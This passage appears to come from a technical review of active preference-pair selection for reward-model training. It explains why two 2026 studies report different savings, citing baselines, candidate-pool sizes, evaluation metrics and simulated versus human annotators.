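Different baselines explain much of the apparent conflict between the two 2026 studies. Oh and colleagues compare active selection with random pairs from the current policy, while the tenfold saving is relative to pairs from the original policy. Online training could account for a large part of that saving without contradicting their findings.

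The number of available pairs may matter too. Gleave and Irving's program chose from 16 existing pairs at a time, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues' could choose from 4,950 for each prompt. A larger set is more likely to include pairs that are much more informative than average. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) widens the choice further by collecting responses from many different language models, then selects a pair using upper and lower bounds on each reward.

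The studies also measure success differently. The fixed-pool studies mostly score predictions over all test pairs, including pairs of poor responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues score only the response that the reward model ranks first out of 100. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on the top of that ranking, so it can improve their measure more than it can improve average accuracy.

The two tenfold savings come from simulated annotators that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and answer every question from one reward function, as the learner assumes. Dwaracherla and colleagues' annotator was noisy, so a lack of noise probably doesn't explain the larger savings. But real annotators also differ systematically from one another, which a single reward function can't represent. The two studies in the table with human answers found savings of zero and 33% on text like their training data,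 and neither used newly generated responses.
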